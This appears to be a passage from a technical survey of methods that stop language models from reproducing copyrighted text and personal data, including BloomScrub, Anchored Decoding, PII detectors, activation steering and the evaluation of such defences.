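### How BloomScrub rewrites quotations

BloomScrub, the system in *Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement*, alternates between searching an answer for quotations and rewriting it:

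1. The chat model writes a complete answer.
2. The software ignores capitals, spaces and punctuation and looks up every run of 25 characters in a Bloom filter that holds the protected texts.
3. It joins neighbouring matches. If k runs in a row match, each starting one character after the last, they form a single quotation of 25 + k − 1 characters.
4. If the longest quotation is shorter than a set limit, the user receives the answer.
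5. Otherwise, the software passes the answer and a list of its quotations to a second model, the rewriter, with an instruction to reword them.
6. The software checks the new version in the same way. After at most five rewrites it gives up. It then releases the answer as it stands or, if the operator has switched on abstention, returns a one-line apology instead.

An exact copy of the invented sentence "The harbour master locked the gate at nine and threw the key into the water" produces 37 matching runs, which join into a quotation of all 61 letters. With a limit of 50 letters, this would trigger a rewrite. The version "At nine the harbour master locked up and flung the key into the sea" would pass, because it shares at most 22 letters in a row with the original.

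Joining the runs also makes the Bloom filter's false matches almost harmless. A single false match is enough to change a word in MemFree, whereas BloomScrub rewrites an original sentence only if 26 neighbouring lookups all give false matches. Even with a false-match rate of 1%, the chance of that is about one in 10⁵².

### What the guarantee covers

With abstention switched on, the software never returns an exact quotation from the protected texts above the length limit. A Bloom filter never misses an entry, so every 25-character run inside such a quotation produces a match and the software finds the whole quotation. The guarantee depends on abstention, which withholds every answer that still fails the check after rewriting, so it holds for any prompt and even with a poor rewriter.

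The guarantee covers only exact runs of characters from texts in the filter, so by itself it is about as weak as MemFree's. MemFree's near-copy of the harbour master's sentence would pass, and the researchers call non-literal copying an open problem. BloomScrub does better than MemFree in practice because a model that rewrites a passage usually changes much more than the limit requires.

### Tests on two news collections

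The researchers tested BloomScrub on two collections, NewsSpan (28,000 *New York Times* articles) and NewsQA (10,000 articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*). For each collection, they fine-tuned a copy of Llama 3.1 8B on the articles, gave it the first 200 tokens of an article and compared its continuation with the next 200. The rewriter was Llama 3.1 8B without this fine-tuning. They also asked factual questions about the articles and scored the answers by word overlap with the correct ones (F1).

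The table compares BloomScrub with a standing instruction not to copy, MemFree, and R-CAD, which lowers the probability of a retrieved passage. The longest shared passage is the longest that any single answer has in common with the article's real continuation. The share of answers with a long quotation counts quotations from anywhere in the collection.

| Defence | NewsSpan: longest shared passage | NewsSpan: answers quoting over 50 characters | NewsSpan: F1 | NewsQA: longest shared passage | NewsQA: answers quoting over 50 characters | NewsQA: F1 |
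|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 542 characters | 62.5% | 47.9% | 314 characters | 58.3% | 27.7% |
| Standing instruction | 542 | 63.7% | 44.2% | 575 | 57.2% | 27.4% |
| MemFree | 73 | 33.4% | 45.0% | 164 | 24.1% | 25.8% |
| R-CAD | 291 | 55.0% | 47.9% | 218 | 43.6% | 27.7% |
| BloomScrub | 54 | 10.9% | 47.8% | 50 | 5.6% | 27.7% |
| BloomScrub with abstention | 41 | 0% | – | 42 | 0% | – |

BloomScrub left the fewest long quotations on both collections. Its lead over MemFree is largest for quotations of 50 to 100 characters, about the length of a sentence. Both methods removed nearly all quotations above 100 characters. On NewsSpan, the share of answers containing one fell from 20.0% without a defence to 0.7% with MemFree and zero with BloomScrub.

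The standing instruction did not reliably help. The share of answers with a long quotation barely changed on either collection, and the F1 score on NewsSpan fell by almost four points. The longest quoted passage on NewsQA grew from 314 to 575 characters, but a maximum depends on one answer, so the increase may be due to chance.

BloomScrub is mainly a defence against the worst cases of copying, and shorter fragments survived it in larger numbers. On NewsSpan, the answer with the most copying shared a total of 63 words with the real continuation, down from 157 without a defence. On NewsQA the total fell only from 117 to 84, hardly better than MemFree's 88. R-CAD did better than BloomScrub on NewsQA on average across all answers and eight measures of similarity, though its answers were less relevant to the prompt.

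Most of the improvement comes from rewriting itself. On NewsSpan, 16.8% of answers still contained a quotation over 50 characters when the rewriter did not receive the list of quotations, compared with 10.9% when it did. On NewsQA, the figures were 12.1% and 5.6%.

### What rewriting does to the facts

The F1 scores that show no loss of accuracy with BloomScrub mostly measure answers that it did not change. The correct answer to a factual question is usually a few words long, too short to contain a 50-character quotation. The scores do show that BloomScrub leaves short answers unchanged, whereas MemFree sometimes changes them.

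The continuations are better evidence, because BloomScrub rewrote many of them. A language model rated them on three qualities from 1 to 5, where higher is better.

| Quality | NewsSpan: no defence | NewsSpan: BloomScrub | NewsQA: no defence | NewsQA: BloomScrub |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance to the prompt | 3.0 | 2.9 | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| Agreement with the real article | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| Freedom from invented details | 2.3 | 2.1 | 2.9 | 2.5 |

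The losses are small on NewsSpan and noticeable on NewsQA. Part of the loss in agreement may be unavoidable, because an undefended model that recites an article gets its facts right by copying them.

Rewriting can also introduce errors. The rewriter has the answer and the quotations but not the original article, so it can't check the figures it rephrases. One published example continues a CNN report on a vaccine trial. In BloomScrub's version, 70% of vaccinated men had a significant reduction in genital warts, "resulting in an 89% decrease", which makes no sense. Either the first model or the rewriter may have caused the error, but in both cases the user would receive it in fluent prose. An operator could reduce this risk by checking that every number and name in the rewritten answer also appears in the first version, and requesting another rewrite if one doesn't.

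### Names that cannot be reworded

Some long quotations cannot be reworded. The researchers give the example of "the Fundamentalist Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints", which is 62 characters long and exceeds a limit of 50 by itself. The rewriter is allowed to leave such names in place. Of the quotations over 50 characters that survived BloomScrub, 27.2% on NewsSpan and 43.3% on NewsQA contained a name of at least 30 characters. Without a defence, the figures were 12.0% and 10.5%.

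The researchers conclude that the rewriter had already reworded most of what it could. That is plausible for NewsQA but less so for NewsSpan, where nearly three-quarters of the surviving quotations contained no fixed name. Some of these may be other fixed phrases, but the rewriter probably also missed some ordinary sentences.

Abstention removes all of them, including the harmless ones, so a system with a limit of 50 characters would refuse to name that church. On NewsSpan, abstention lowered average relevance from 2.9 to 2.6. Refusals explain most of that drop, because if 10.9% of answers fall from 2.9 to the lowest score of 1, the average falls by about 0.2. The score for freedom from invented details rose from 2.1 to 2.4 because refusals contain no invented details. An operator who tracked only that score would wrongly conclude that refusing had improved the system.

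These refusal rates come from prompts that the researchers chose because they elicit copying, so ordinary users would see far fewer refusals. The operator can reduce them further by raising the limit. With a limit of 100 characters, BloomScrub would almost never have had to abstain in these tests, because it left quotations of that length in none of the NewsSpan answers and 0.1% of the NewsQA ones. The operator could also subtract known names from a quotation before measuring its length. This would weaken the guarantee slightly, but nobody is likely to object.

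### The cost of extra model calls

Each rewrite generates the whole answer again. If the rewriter is as large as the chat model, one rewrite roughly doubles the generation time and five make it about six times as long. In the NewsSpan test, stricter limits led to more rewrites, but the average stayed at around two or fewer per answer even at the strictest setting.

Most ordinary answers need no rewrite. Aerni and colleagues found a 100-character match in 2.5% of everyday answers. If the operator set the limit at that length and each of these answers took one rewrite, total computation would rise by about 2.5%. Every user has to wait, though, because even a harmless answer must be complete before it can be checked. Checking one paragraph at a time would shorten the wait, provided that each check also covers the end of the previous paragraph.

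A smaller rewriter takes less computing time. *LLM-Redactor* (2026) reports a typical delay of 1.7 to 2.5 seconds when a local model of about 3 billion weights rephrases requests to remove private details before they go to an outside service. Replacing the details with labels took 14 to 28 milliseconds.

### Masking personal data

BloomScrub's 50-character limit doesn't protect something as short as a phone number. Software can instead look for particular kinds of personal data and replace each instance with a label such as "[phone number]". This leaves the rest of the answer intact and doesn't require a list of protected values.

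The simplest detectors use written rules that describe the format of a value. A rule for email addresses, for example, matches a group of characters followed by an @ sign and a domain name. Rules suit personal data that has a fixed format. *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (2026) places such data among the highest-risk types and describes rules for email addresses, IP addresses and US phone numbers that outperformed the strongest earlier ones.

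Names have no fixed format, so rules alone miss them. *Redacting Personal Data* (2026) tested this on software that turns CVs into profiles and has to remove personal data before sending the text to a model. Rules caught 88.9% of the personal data but missed every name that the developer had not listed in advance. Presidio, a widely used open-source tool from Microsoft that combines rules with a small name-recognition model, caught all of it. The fastest combination of this kind also caught everything and added 13 milliseconds to a model call that took about nine seconds.

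An operator must also choose what replaces the detected value. Presidio can insert a label, hide some of the characters or replace the value with a hash. *SurrogateShield* (2026) instead inserts a realistic false value of the same type, which keeps the text natural. This is useful when the text is being sent to an outside model, but it is a bad idea in an answer to a user, who may call an invented phone number and reach a stranger. A label at least shows the user that something is missing.

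### How accurate the detectors are

A detector's precision is the share of the text it flags that is personal data, and its recall is the share of the personal data that it flags. Low recall lets private details through, while low precision removes harmless parts of an answer. F1 here is the harmonic mean of the two, 2PR / (P + R), and differs from the word-overlap score in the question-answering tests.

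The perfect result for Presidio came from a single small workflow. *REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) compared five detectors on 1,000 synthetic records in 25 languages, covering 51 types of personal data. The most sensitive group of types includes health, religion, criminal offences and dates of birth.

| Detector | F1, partial matches count | F1, exact boundaries only | Recall on the most sensitive data |
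|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 0.195 | 0.145 | 0.07 |
| GLiNER, a small model for finding names and other terms | 0.320 | 0.293 | 0.42 |
| OpenAI's Privacy Filter | 0.512 | 0.171 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.597 | 0.558 | 0.74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.636 | 0.602 | 0.77 |

Presidio missed 93% of the most sensitive data. It found only 2% of partial mentions, such as an initial with a surname or the last four digits of a number, compared with 84% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The exact-boundary column matters for masking because a mask that starts two digits late leaves those digits visible. Privacy Filter's score falls from 0.512 to 0.171 when exact boundaries are required. The dedicated detectors were at some disadvantage because they do not use the benchmark's 51 categories, but an operator would face the same mismatch with its own policy.

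OpenAI (2026) released Privacy Filter, a free model that labels each token of a text as ordinary or as part of one of eight kinds of private data, including names, addresses, account numbers and passwords. It labels the whole text in a single pass, so it runs much faster than a model that has to write an answer. Its results vary widely with the test. It reached 94% precision and 98% recall on a standard synthetic benchmark, but 41% precision and 80% recall on a set of legal and medical questions. The second test counts only the details of the person asking, so every correctly spotted name of a doctor or landlord counts as a mistake. After further training on a tenth of that set's training data, both precision and recall rose to 96%.

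*GLiNER2-PII* (2026), by other researchers, reports a similar gap. Privacy Filter had 25% to 27% precision and 64% to 67% recall on legal and medical text. The GLiNER2-PII model had 72% recall on the legal text and 68% on the medical text. Operators should therefore expect any of these detectors to miss around a third of the personal data in a field it was not tuned for.

Precision is likely to be even lower on a chatbot's answers, because most contain no personal data, while the *REDACT* records contain an average of 24 pieces each.

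Chat answers are also hard to filter because the clue to what a value means is often in the user's question. In OpenAI's tests on short English examples, Privacy Filter found 92% of phone numbers when a phrase such as "my home landline number" came just before them, 57% when the phrase came just after, and 32% when the number stood alone. If a user asks for somebody's number and the model replies with only the digits, a filter that checks only the reply will probably miss it. The operator can run the filter on the question and answer together and mask only the answer.

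Most of these tests used documents or prompts. Ahrend, Eder and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Reasoning Traces*, checked model outputs, although the personal data came from the prompt, not from training. They placed invented details in the prompts of six models whose policy was not to repeat them. When asked directly for a detail, the models repeated it in 52% of cases on average, and in 86% when asked to reason step by step. An operator who shows or stores a model's reasoning therefore has to mask that text as well as the final answer.

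Ahrend and colleagues then tried four detectors on the outputs and found that none was best for every model. Their rules had no pattern for names or job titles and recognised phone numbers by a plus sign, so they would miss a number written without the country code. A second language model used as a judge could detect personal data in any wording. In early trials, however, it tended to repeat its instructions and give long answers, which risked exposing the data again, so the researchers limited it to short answers in a fixed format.

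### Telling private facts from public ones

Even a system that detected every name and number would still need a way to choose which ones to mask. A helpline number and a private person's mobile number have the same format, but only the helpline number belongs in an answer. A name can also refer to something other than a person, such as the John Hancock Center in Chicago.

Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues (2026) based *RedactionBench* on contextual integrity, the theory that whether a fact is private depends on who holds it, why, and in what setting. For example, a phone number is harmless in a public directory but not in a medical record. They labelled details in 200 documents, most of them based on real ones, as either details a system should always mask or details that depend on context. The score rises when a system masks the first group and falls when it masks harmless text.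 Context-dependent details don't affect the score as long as the system masks them cleanly.

Of the 35 models tested, large general-purpose models with file-editing tools did best, averaging 0.71 out of 1. Privacy Filter scored 0.58. On a subset of 48 documents, the best models scored 0.81, and the pooled decisions of human volunteers scored 0.77.

A perfect score is unattainable because the volunteers disagreed about what to mask. The 85 volunteers masked 89.4% of the details that the benchmark classes as always sensitive and left 94.1% of the harmless text visible, but they masked 47.7% of the context-dependent details. Some masked nearly all of these and others hardly any, so the disagreement reflects different views of privacy more than carelessness. An operator has to write down its own policy before it can measure whether a detector follows that policy.

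OpenAI designed Privacy Filter to leave public information alone, but it sometimes masks too much. In OpenAI's own demonstration, the filter correctly masks the sender's name and phone number in a sample business email, but it also masks the date of a product launch, which identifies nobody and is the main point of the message. OpenAI lists over-masking of public entities and places among the filter's known failures. The company has also trained an internal version that separates private addresses from public ones, such as an official state residence. Users can't change the categories with instructions, so applying a different policy requires further training.

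An operator with access to the training data could combine a detector with a list of values taken from private records. The detector would find each phone number, address or date in an answer, and the software would mask only those on the list, so helplines and the birthdays of historical figures would stay visible. The list should pair each value with the person's name, because thousands of people share any given birthday and unrelated matches would otherwise be common. Pairing also makes a stolen list harder to exploit, because an attacker could test every phone number but would face far more combinations of names and numbers. The software would still need a way to recognise the person when the answer uses only a first name or "her".

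## Defences that need no list: blending in a safer model and steering

A list of protected passages may be incomplete or too large to search, and an operator who can't see a model's training data may be unable to compile one. Some defences don't need a list. One group blends the model's probabilities with those of a second model that never saw the protected text. Another changes the model's internal activity when it seems to be reciting training text.

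### Near access-freeness

Under US law, proving that someone copied a work requires evidence that they had access to it and that the result is substantially similar. A model trained without a certain novel had no access to it, so any resemblance in its output is a coincidence. In *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023) turned this idea into a mathematical condition called near access-freeness, which limits how much a model's output probabilities may differ from those of a "safe" model that never saw the work.

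Let safe_C be a model trained without the work C, and let p be the model in use. In the strictest version, p is k-near access-free if, for every prompt x, every protected work C and every possible output y,

log₂ [ p(y | x) / safe_C(y | x) ] ≤ k.

No output is then more than 2ᵏ times as likely as it would be from the safe model. The same holds for any set of outputs E, because the probabilities simply add up:

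p(E | x) ≤ 2ᵏ × safe_C(E | x).

The set E can contain every near-copy and close paraphrase of the work, so the bound covers approximate copying without needing a definition of it that a computer can apply. Suppose the safe model gives each token of a fifty-token passage a probability of 5%. It would produce the whole passage about once in 10⁶⁵ attempts. With k = 20 bits, the model in use could be about a million times more likely to produce it, which is still only about once in 10⁵⁹ attempts.

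A looser version limits the logarithm's average over the model's outputs, called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, instead of its maximum. Vyas and colleagues show that this gives a similar bound only if the logarithm is nearly always close to its average, and even then with an added error term.

Unlike differential privacy, near access-freeness restricts only what a model outputs. A model whose weights encoded its whole training set could satisfy it.

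### How Anchored Decoding blends two models

*Anchored Decoding*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, applies the average version to existing models. It runs a large "risky" model, trained on the usual mixture of sources, beside a small "safe" model trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. For each token, the software looks for the probabilities closest to the risky model's whose KL divergence from the safe model's stays within a budget kₜ:

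D(p ‖ p_safe) = Σ p(y) × ln [ p(y) / p_safe(y) ] ≤ kₜ.

The budget is in nats, the unit that comes from using natural logarithms. One nat is about 1.44 bits. The solution is a weighted geometric mean of the two models' probabilities,

p(y) = p_safe(y)^(1−w) × p_risky(y)^w / Z,

where w is the weight on the risky model and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. If the risky model already fits the budget, w is 1 and nothing changes. Otherwise the software searches for the w that uses up the budget exactly.

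In the invented sentence about the harbour master, the text so far is "The harbour master locked the". The risky model has memorised the sentence and gives "gate" 97%, "door" 2% and "chest" 1%. The safe model gives them 5%, 60% and 35%. With a budget of 1.5 nats, w is about 0.59. The geometric means are then 0.288, 0.081 and 0.043, and dividing by their sum, 0.411, gives probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%.

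| Budget for this token | Weight w on the risky model | gate | door | chest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 nats | 0 | 5% | 60% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 38% | 40% | 22% |
| 1.5 | 0.59 | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| 2.8 or more | 1 | 97% | 2% | 1% |

The chances of copying each word multiply, so even a 70% chance per word makes copying a long passage very unlikely. If fifty words in a row were like this one, the undefended model would recite all of them 22% of the time and the blend about twice in a hundred million attempts. Blending should also produce fewer broken words than R-CAD, because the result always lies between two models that both write sensible English.

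### Suspicious prompts and unspent budget

Copying tends to start early in an answer, particularly when the prompt quotes the opening of a famous book. The software therefore checks the prompt before generating the answer. For each prompt token, it computes ln(p_risky / p_safe), which is large when the risky model gives the token a much higher probability than the safe model does. It averages the five largest positive values and subtracts this average from the budget.

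The software also carries unspent budget forward. Where the two models agree, the blend costs almost nothing, and later tokens can use what is left. The budget for token t, counting from zero, is

kₜ = max(0, (t + 1) × k − amount spent so far − deduction),

where k is the allowance per token that the operator chooses. With k = 1.5 and a deduction of 3, the first two tokens have no budget and come entirely from the safe model. The third has 1.5 nats. In the researchers' tests, leaving out the deduction or the carrying forward gave a worse balance between copying and quality.

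Carrying budget forward also weakens the protection. If both models would write every second word of the memorised sentence anyway, each of the other words has 3 nats available, more than the 2.8 it needs, and the blend is the same as the risky model. A passage is safe only if the two models' average disagreement per word exceeds the allowance. In the researchers' experiments at k = 3, the budget rarely restricted the risky model, even on prompts from copyrighted books.

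### The test on 16 novels

The 16-novel test in which MemFree did poorly also covered the other defences. Its passages come from CopyBench, an existing benchmark. The three risky models were Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 4 Scout, and the two safe ones were Comma 7B and the researchers' own TinyComma 1.8B. Only TinyComma and Llama 3.1 share a vocabulary. The other pairs split words into different tokens, so the researchers blended their probabilities one byte at a time.

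Their copying-reduction score shows how much of the gap between the risky and the safe model a defence closes:

reduction = (m_risky − m) / (m_risky − m_safe),

where m is the amount of copying with the defence. If the longest copied run is 40 words for the risky model, 4 for the safe one and 13 with the defence, the reduction is 27/36, or 75%. The researchers average this over six measures, three of which are the longest shared run in words, the longest in characters and the total length of shared runs. The average can hide a long copy if the other measures improve.

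According to the abstract, the method closes "up to 75%" of the gap, but in the results 75% is the minimum target, and Anchored Decoding reached it in all six pairings. The table shows each method's best results among the settings that met the target. The first figure in each cell is the share of claims in generated biographies that web searches supported, and the second is fluency, rated from 1 to 5 by a language model.

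| Method | TinyComma + Llama 3.1 70B | Comma 7B + Llama 3.1 70B | Comma 7B + Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe model alone | 9% / 3.0 | 16% / 4.1 | 16% / 4.1 |
| R-CAD | 37% / 3.4 | 46% / 3.5 | 36% / 3.5 |
| CP-Fuse | 20% / 3.2 | 23% / 3.8 | 37% / 4.3 |
| TokenSwap | 44% / 3.8 | 49% / 3.9 | Missed the target |
| Anchored Decoding | 53% / 4.0 | 52% / 4.2 | 56% / 4.5 |

The table ranks the defences but doesn't show how much accuracy they lose, because it has no row for the undefended model, whose reduction is zero by definition. In a separate comparison, the researchers report that the blend of TinyComma and Llama 3.1 at k = 1.5 performed comparably to Llama 3.1 alone on factual questions, news summaries and programming tasks.

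Accuracy falls mainly on obscure facts. The software treats a fact that only the large, risky model has learned like a memorised passage, because in both cases that model gives the text a much higher probability than the safe one does. As the researchers raised the budget, accuracy recovered quickly on biographies of well-known people but slowly on those of little-known people. A better safe model should reduce this loss.

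With TinyComma and Llama 3.1, generation took about 1.1 times as long as with Llama 3.1 alone, since the small model adds only 2.6% to the arithmetic. Blending by bytes took 1.5 times as long as the undefended model, and the deduction delayed the first byte from 0.14 seconds to 3.6 seconds. Without the deduction, it took 1.2 times as long, and the first byte arrived after 0.19 seconds.

### CP-Fuse and TokenSwap

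CP-Fuse blends two models, neither of which has to be trained on openly licensed text. Its developers assume that the models are of similar quality and were trained on separate halves of the data, so that no protected passage is in both. For each token, CP-Fuse chooses probabilities that keep the blend's total divergence from either model as small as possible, including over the text written so far. If that text is much more likely under one model than the other, the blend gives more weight to the model that gave it the lower probability, which presumably hasn't memorised it.

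With this method, nobody has to decide which passages need protection. But an operator has to train both models and make sure that copies of a passage don't end up in both halves of the training data, which is hard with web data and impossible for a model that is already trained. CP-Fuse also has no setting that trades protection for quality. In the tests above, it reached the 75% target in all six pairings, but only 18% to 37% of its biographical claims had support. The comparison is somewhat unfair to CP-Fuse, because the tests paired a strong model with a weak one and it is designed for two strong ones.

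TokenSwap relies on small models memorising less than large ones. For 110 common English words, such as "the", "into" and "was", it replaces the large model's probabilities with those from a small model, and it leaves the probabilities of all other tokens unchanged. Seven of the fifteen words in the harbour master's sentence are on the list, so the swap has several chances to break the recitation. But some of those swaps won't change the output, because almost any model would write "the" after "locked".

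TokenSwap reached the target in five of the six pairings, with 37% to 49% of claims supported. It needs no special training data, but it offers no bound, and its word list works only for English. It can't interrupt a passage with few of these words, such as a list of names or a block of code. In the TinyComma and Llama 3.1 pairing, both TokenSwap and CP-Fuse took about 1.3 times as long as the undefended model.

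Operators without access to a model's probabilities could blend whole answers instead. In *Ensemble Privacy Defense for Knowledge-Intensive LLMs against Membership Inference Attacks*, Fu, Ni and colleagues (2026) send each question to a fine-tuned model and its base model, and a third model writes the final answer from the two responses. Their design also gives the third model each response's average token probability, which many rented services don't return. They tested whether an outsider could tell which records were in the training data, not how much text leaked. Averaged over seven attacks, the outsider's score fell from 0.67 to 0.53, where 0.5 is chance. Adding noise to the model's probabilities lowered it to 0.55 without a third model.

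### Why a bound is not a promise

A bound on divergence limits how much likelier a copy can be than under the safe model, but copies can still occur. With k = 1.5 and answers of 200 tokens, the total budget is 300 nats, so even the strict version would allow an output to be e³⁰⁰ (roughly 10¹³⁰) times as likely as under the safe model. That still rules out copying a passage to which the safe model gives, say, 5% per token. If the safe model typically gives the passage more than 22% per token, the bound on the copy's probability exceeds one and excludes nothing. Openly licensed text can also contain famous quotations, for example in forum posts, so the safe model may have memorised some protected lines itself.

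The average version allows more copying. If the safe model gives each token of the fifty-token passage a probability of 5%, a model that recited the passage in half of its answers and matched the safe model in the other half would have a divergence of about 74 nats, within the 75 allowed for fifty tokens at k = 1.5. Anchored Decoding is stricter because its limit applies at every token. The researchers also describe a variant for the strict version, which caps each word at e^kₜ times its probability under the safe model. In the harbour master example with 1.5 nats, the cap holds "gate" at 22%, compared with 70% for the standard method. The variant wrote more fluently for a given reduction in copying but got fewer facts right.

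The limit also applies to each answer separately. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2025) proves that a model can satisfy near access-freeness with any k above zero and still let a user reconstruct its entire training set by asking enough questions. The model can encode each bit of a text as a slight bias in its answers, like that of a coin that lands heads 51% of the time, which a user can detect over many thousands of samples. Similarly, a user who requests a novel page by page from an Anchored Decoding system gets a new budget for every page.

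Cohen also found a weakness in the original method of Vyas and colleagues, which combines two models trained on separate parts of the data. Its bound can vary with the prompt. Cohen constructs a training procedure for which a prompt that only describes the ideas of a work makes the combined model return the work in full. Both constructions are deliberately contrived, and Cohen accepts that near access-freeness may protect well in many natural settings, but they show that the definition alone doesn't guarantee protection. Cohen also credits Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann with a legal objection, that people who copy a work can't defend themselves by showing they would otherwise have copied it from somewhere else.

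The bound suits personal data poorly, because a few bits can be a serious leak when they describe a person, though not when they come from a novel. Vyas and colleagues say that their framework doesn't address privacy. If each digit of a ten-digit phone number is one token and the safe model gives it a probability of 10%, reciting the number uses about 23 nats of the budget. With k = 1.5 and no deduction, six earlier tokens on which the models agree would leave enough unused budget to allow this.

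### Steering the model's internal activity

Blending requires a second model for every answer. Activation steering instead changes the hidden state, the list of numbers that a layer of the network computes for each token. The usual form adds the same vector at every token, which disturbs ordinary text as much as recited training data. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* proposes a version that acts only when it detects likely recitation.

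The method, Gated Subspace Steering, uses two vectors, a probe u and a correction v. At each token the software multiplies the hidden state h by the probe, number by number, and adds up the products to get a single score, u·h. If the size of this score exceeds a threshold ε, the software changes the hidden state to

h′ = h − β (u·h) v,

where β sets the strength. Otherwise it leaves h alone.

The researchers find u and v in advance by running the model and a reference model on the same sequences, to which the reference model has had less exposure. They mark the tokens that the main model gives a higher probability, then compute the pair of vectors that most reduces those probabilities while keeping the probe's score small on the remaining tokens. Across twelve combinations of model and dataset, a tenth of the tokens accounted for 30% to 89% of the total advantage, which is a good reason to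 steer only on selected tokens.

The running system needs no list, but calibration still requires a sample of known training text. An operator should also test passages that weren't in that sample.

On Pythia 6.9B, the share of test sequences that the model recited fell from 89.3% to 7.0%. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 19.5 to 29.2, meaning the typical probability of the correct next token fell by a third. With a rival method that edits the weights, the model still recited 14.7% of the sequences, but perplexity rose only to 23.3.

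The researchers also tried a cautious version that acts only after the score exceeds the threshold at two consecutive tokens. The table compares the two versions on a pretrained Pythia model and on Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned on either mathematics problems or records of personal data. The quality column gives perplexity for Pythia (lower is better) and a task score for Qwen (higher is better).

| Model and text | Recited: no steering | Recited: one token | Recited: two in a row | Quality: none / one / two |
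|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B, training text | 66.5% | 14.2% | 17.5% | 22.4 / 24.9 / 24.0 |
| Qwen, mathematics | 99.7% | 53.8% | 84.8% | 0.98 / 0.78 / 0.94 |
| Qwen, personal records seen 3 times | 77% | 1% | 35% | 0.61 / 0.22 / 0.47 |
| Qwen, personal records seen 8 times | 100% | 84% | 100% | 0.60 / 0.47 / 0.57 |

The cautious version works nearly as well on Pythia and does less damage. Neither version is satisfactory on the personal records. Almost complete protection of records that the model saw three times lowered the quality score by nearly two-thirds, and steering barely protected records that it saw eight times.

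### An information bottleneck before the output

*An Information Bottleneck for Post-hoc Memorization Mitigation in LLMs* (El Zein, Kumar and Henderson, 2026) inserts a new layer just before the step that turns the hidden state into token probabilities. During training, the layer adds noise to the hidden states, and a penalty discourages it from passing on more information than needed. This compression is intended to keep general knowledge but remove the fine detail needed for exact recitation. The original weights stay fixed, and the layer adds no noise when the model is used.

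Unlike the calibration for steering, this training doesn't use the protected text. The researchers trained the layer on a public collection of reasoning exercises, which took about eight hours per model. As a control, they trained an ordinary layer in the same position without the noise or the penalty. They then counted the overlapping passages of each book that the model had at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of continuing exactly.

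| Llama 3.1 8B | No added layer | Ordinary layer | Bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Animal Farm* | 1,506 | 502 | 106 |
| *The Fellowship of the Ring* | 1,454 | 556 | 48 |
| *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* | 1,485 | 974 | 351 |
| *Crime and Punishment* | 1,432 | 1,219 | 957 |

The bottleneck removed far more than the ordinary layer, but the ordinary layer alone removed two-thirds of the *Animal Farm* passages. Almost any disturbance near the output makes exact recitation less likely. The count also excludes near-copies, which is a serious gap after the experience with MemFree, because a continuation with one altered token would register as a success.

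Llama's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 64.0% to 59.8% with the bottleneck and to 60.0% with the ordinary layer, so nearly all of the loss came from adding a layer at all. Its score for following instructions rose from 15.5% to 25.2% with either layer, probably because the training exercises contained instructions. Qwen3 8B's MMLU score barely changed, from 49.7% to 49.5%, but it had recited much less to begin with. The number of passages it recited from *Animal Farm* fell from 32 to 11. The bottleneck made generation 9% to 10% slower in both models.

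## Testing how much leakage is removed and how much accuracy is lost

Researchers have tested these defences on different models, with different texts and different measures of copying, so the published figures can't be combined into one ranking. MemFree, for example, stopped nearly all exact copying in its developers' own experiment but did poorly in two later ones. An operator therefore has to test a defence on its own model. It needs to decide which passages to use, what to compare the results with, what counts as a copy and how many answers to sample. Then it can measure how the defence affects answer quality.

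### Choosing passages that the model reproduces

The test needs passages that the undefended model recites, and these are harder to find than they seem. Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, searched ten million sentences of training data for passages that the open model OLMo 7B had memorised. They first had the model predict every token of a sentence from the real tokens before it, which takes a single run. A stretch of twenty tokens became a candidate if the predictions for it scored above 0.5 on BLEU. They then gave the model only the text before the stretch and had it write the twenty tokens itself.

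Of 6,831 candidates, 634 scored at least 0.75 in the second check, and the model reproduced 336 exactly. The first check in effect corrects the model after every mistake, whereas in real use one wrong token often makes the rest wrong too. If the researchers had tested on all the candidates, a defence that did nothing would have appeared to stop 91% of the copying.

A random sample of protected text can also produce too little copying to test a defence. For *COPYBENCH*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2024) asked models to continue 758 passages from 16 copyrighted novels, wording the request three ways for each passage. Llama 2 13B copied in 0.1% of the 2,274 cases, which is two or three answers. MemFree removed all of them, but two or three answers are too few to show how well it works.

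Wei and colleagues avoided this by making the model memorise the text. Their benchmark, CoTaEval (2024), was the first to measure both how well copyright defences work and what they damage. They fine-tuned the chat version of Llama 2 7B on a collection of CNN articles, ranked the articles by how predictable they were to the original model, and protected the first 1,000. The fine-tuning made the model copy a lot, but it also lowered its score on the MMLU knowledge test from 48.2% to 35.3% before any defence was applied. A defence may behave differently on a model that memorised its passages during ordinary training.

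CoTaEval's second setting uses the news articles and 500 book chapters, and puts the protected text in the prompt, as if a search tool had fetched it. This setting matters for any service that can search the web, because a model can copy a page it has just received without having memorised it. An operator should report the two settings separately, because some defences suit only one of them. R-CAD lowers the probability of a passage by comparing the model's scores with and without that passage in the prompt, so Wei and colleagues apply it only to memorised text.

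A defence should also be tested on passages that were not used to tune it. Hakimi and colleagues used 240 of their 634 passages while developing their method, and they warn that the full set is not a held-out test. If an operator adjusts a match threshold until it catches every known leak, the threshold will look more effective on those leaks than on new ones.

### Comparing with a model that never saw the text

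Some matches come from guesswork or common phrasing, and a defence doesn't need to remove them. The cleanest way to measure how many is to train a second model on the same data without the protected text and give it the same test. Retraining a large model is usually too expensive, but a version saved earlier in training can stand in for the second model. Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, compared OLMo 3 32B before and after a late stage of training that included a particular collection of code. The later version reproduced 1.6% of the tested Python functions nearly word for word, compared with 1.2% for the earlier version.

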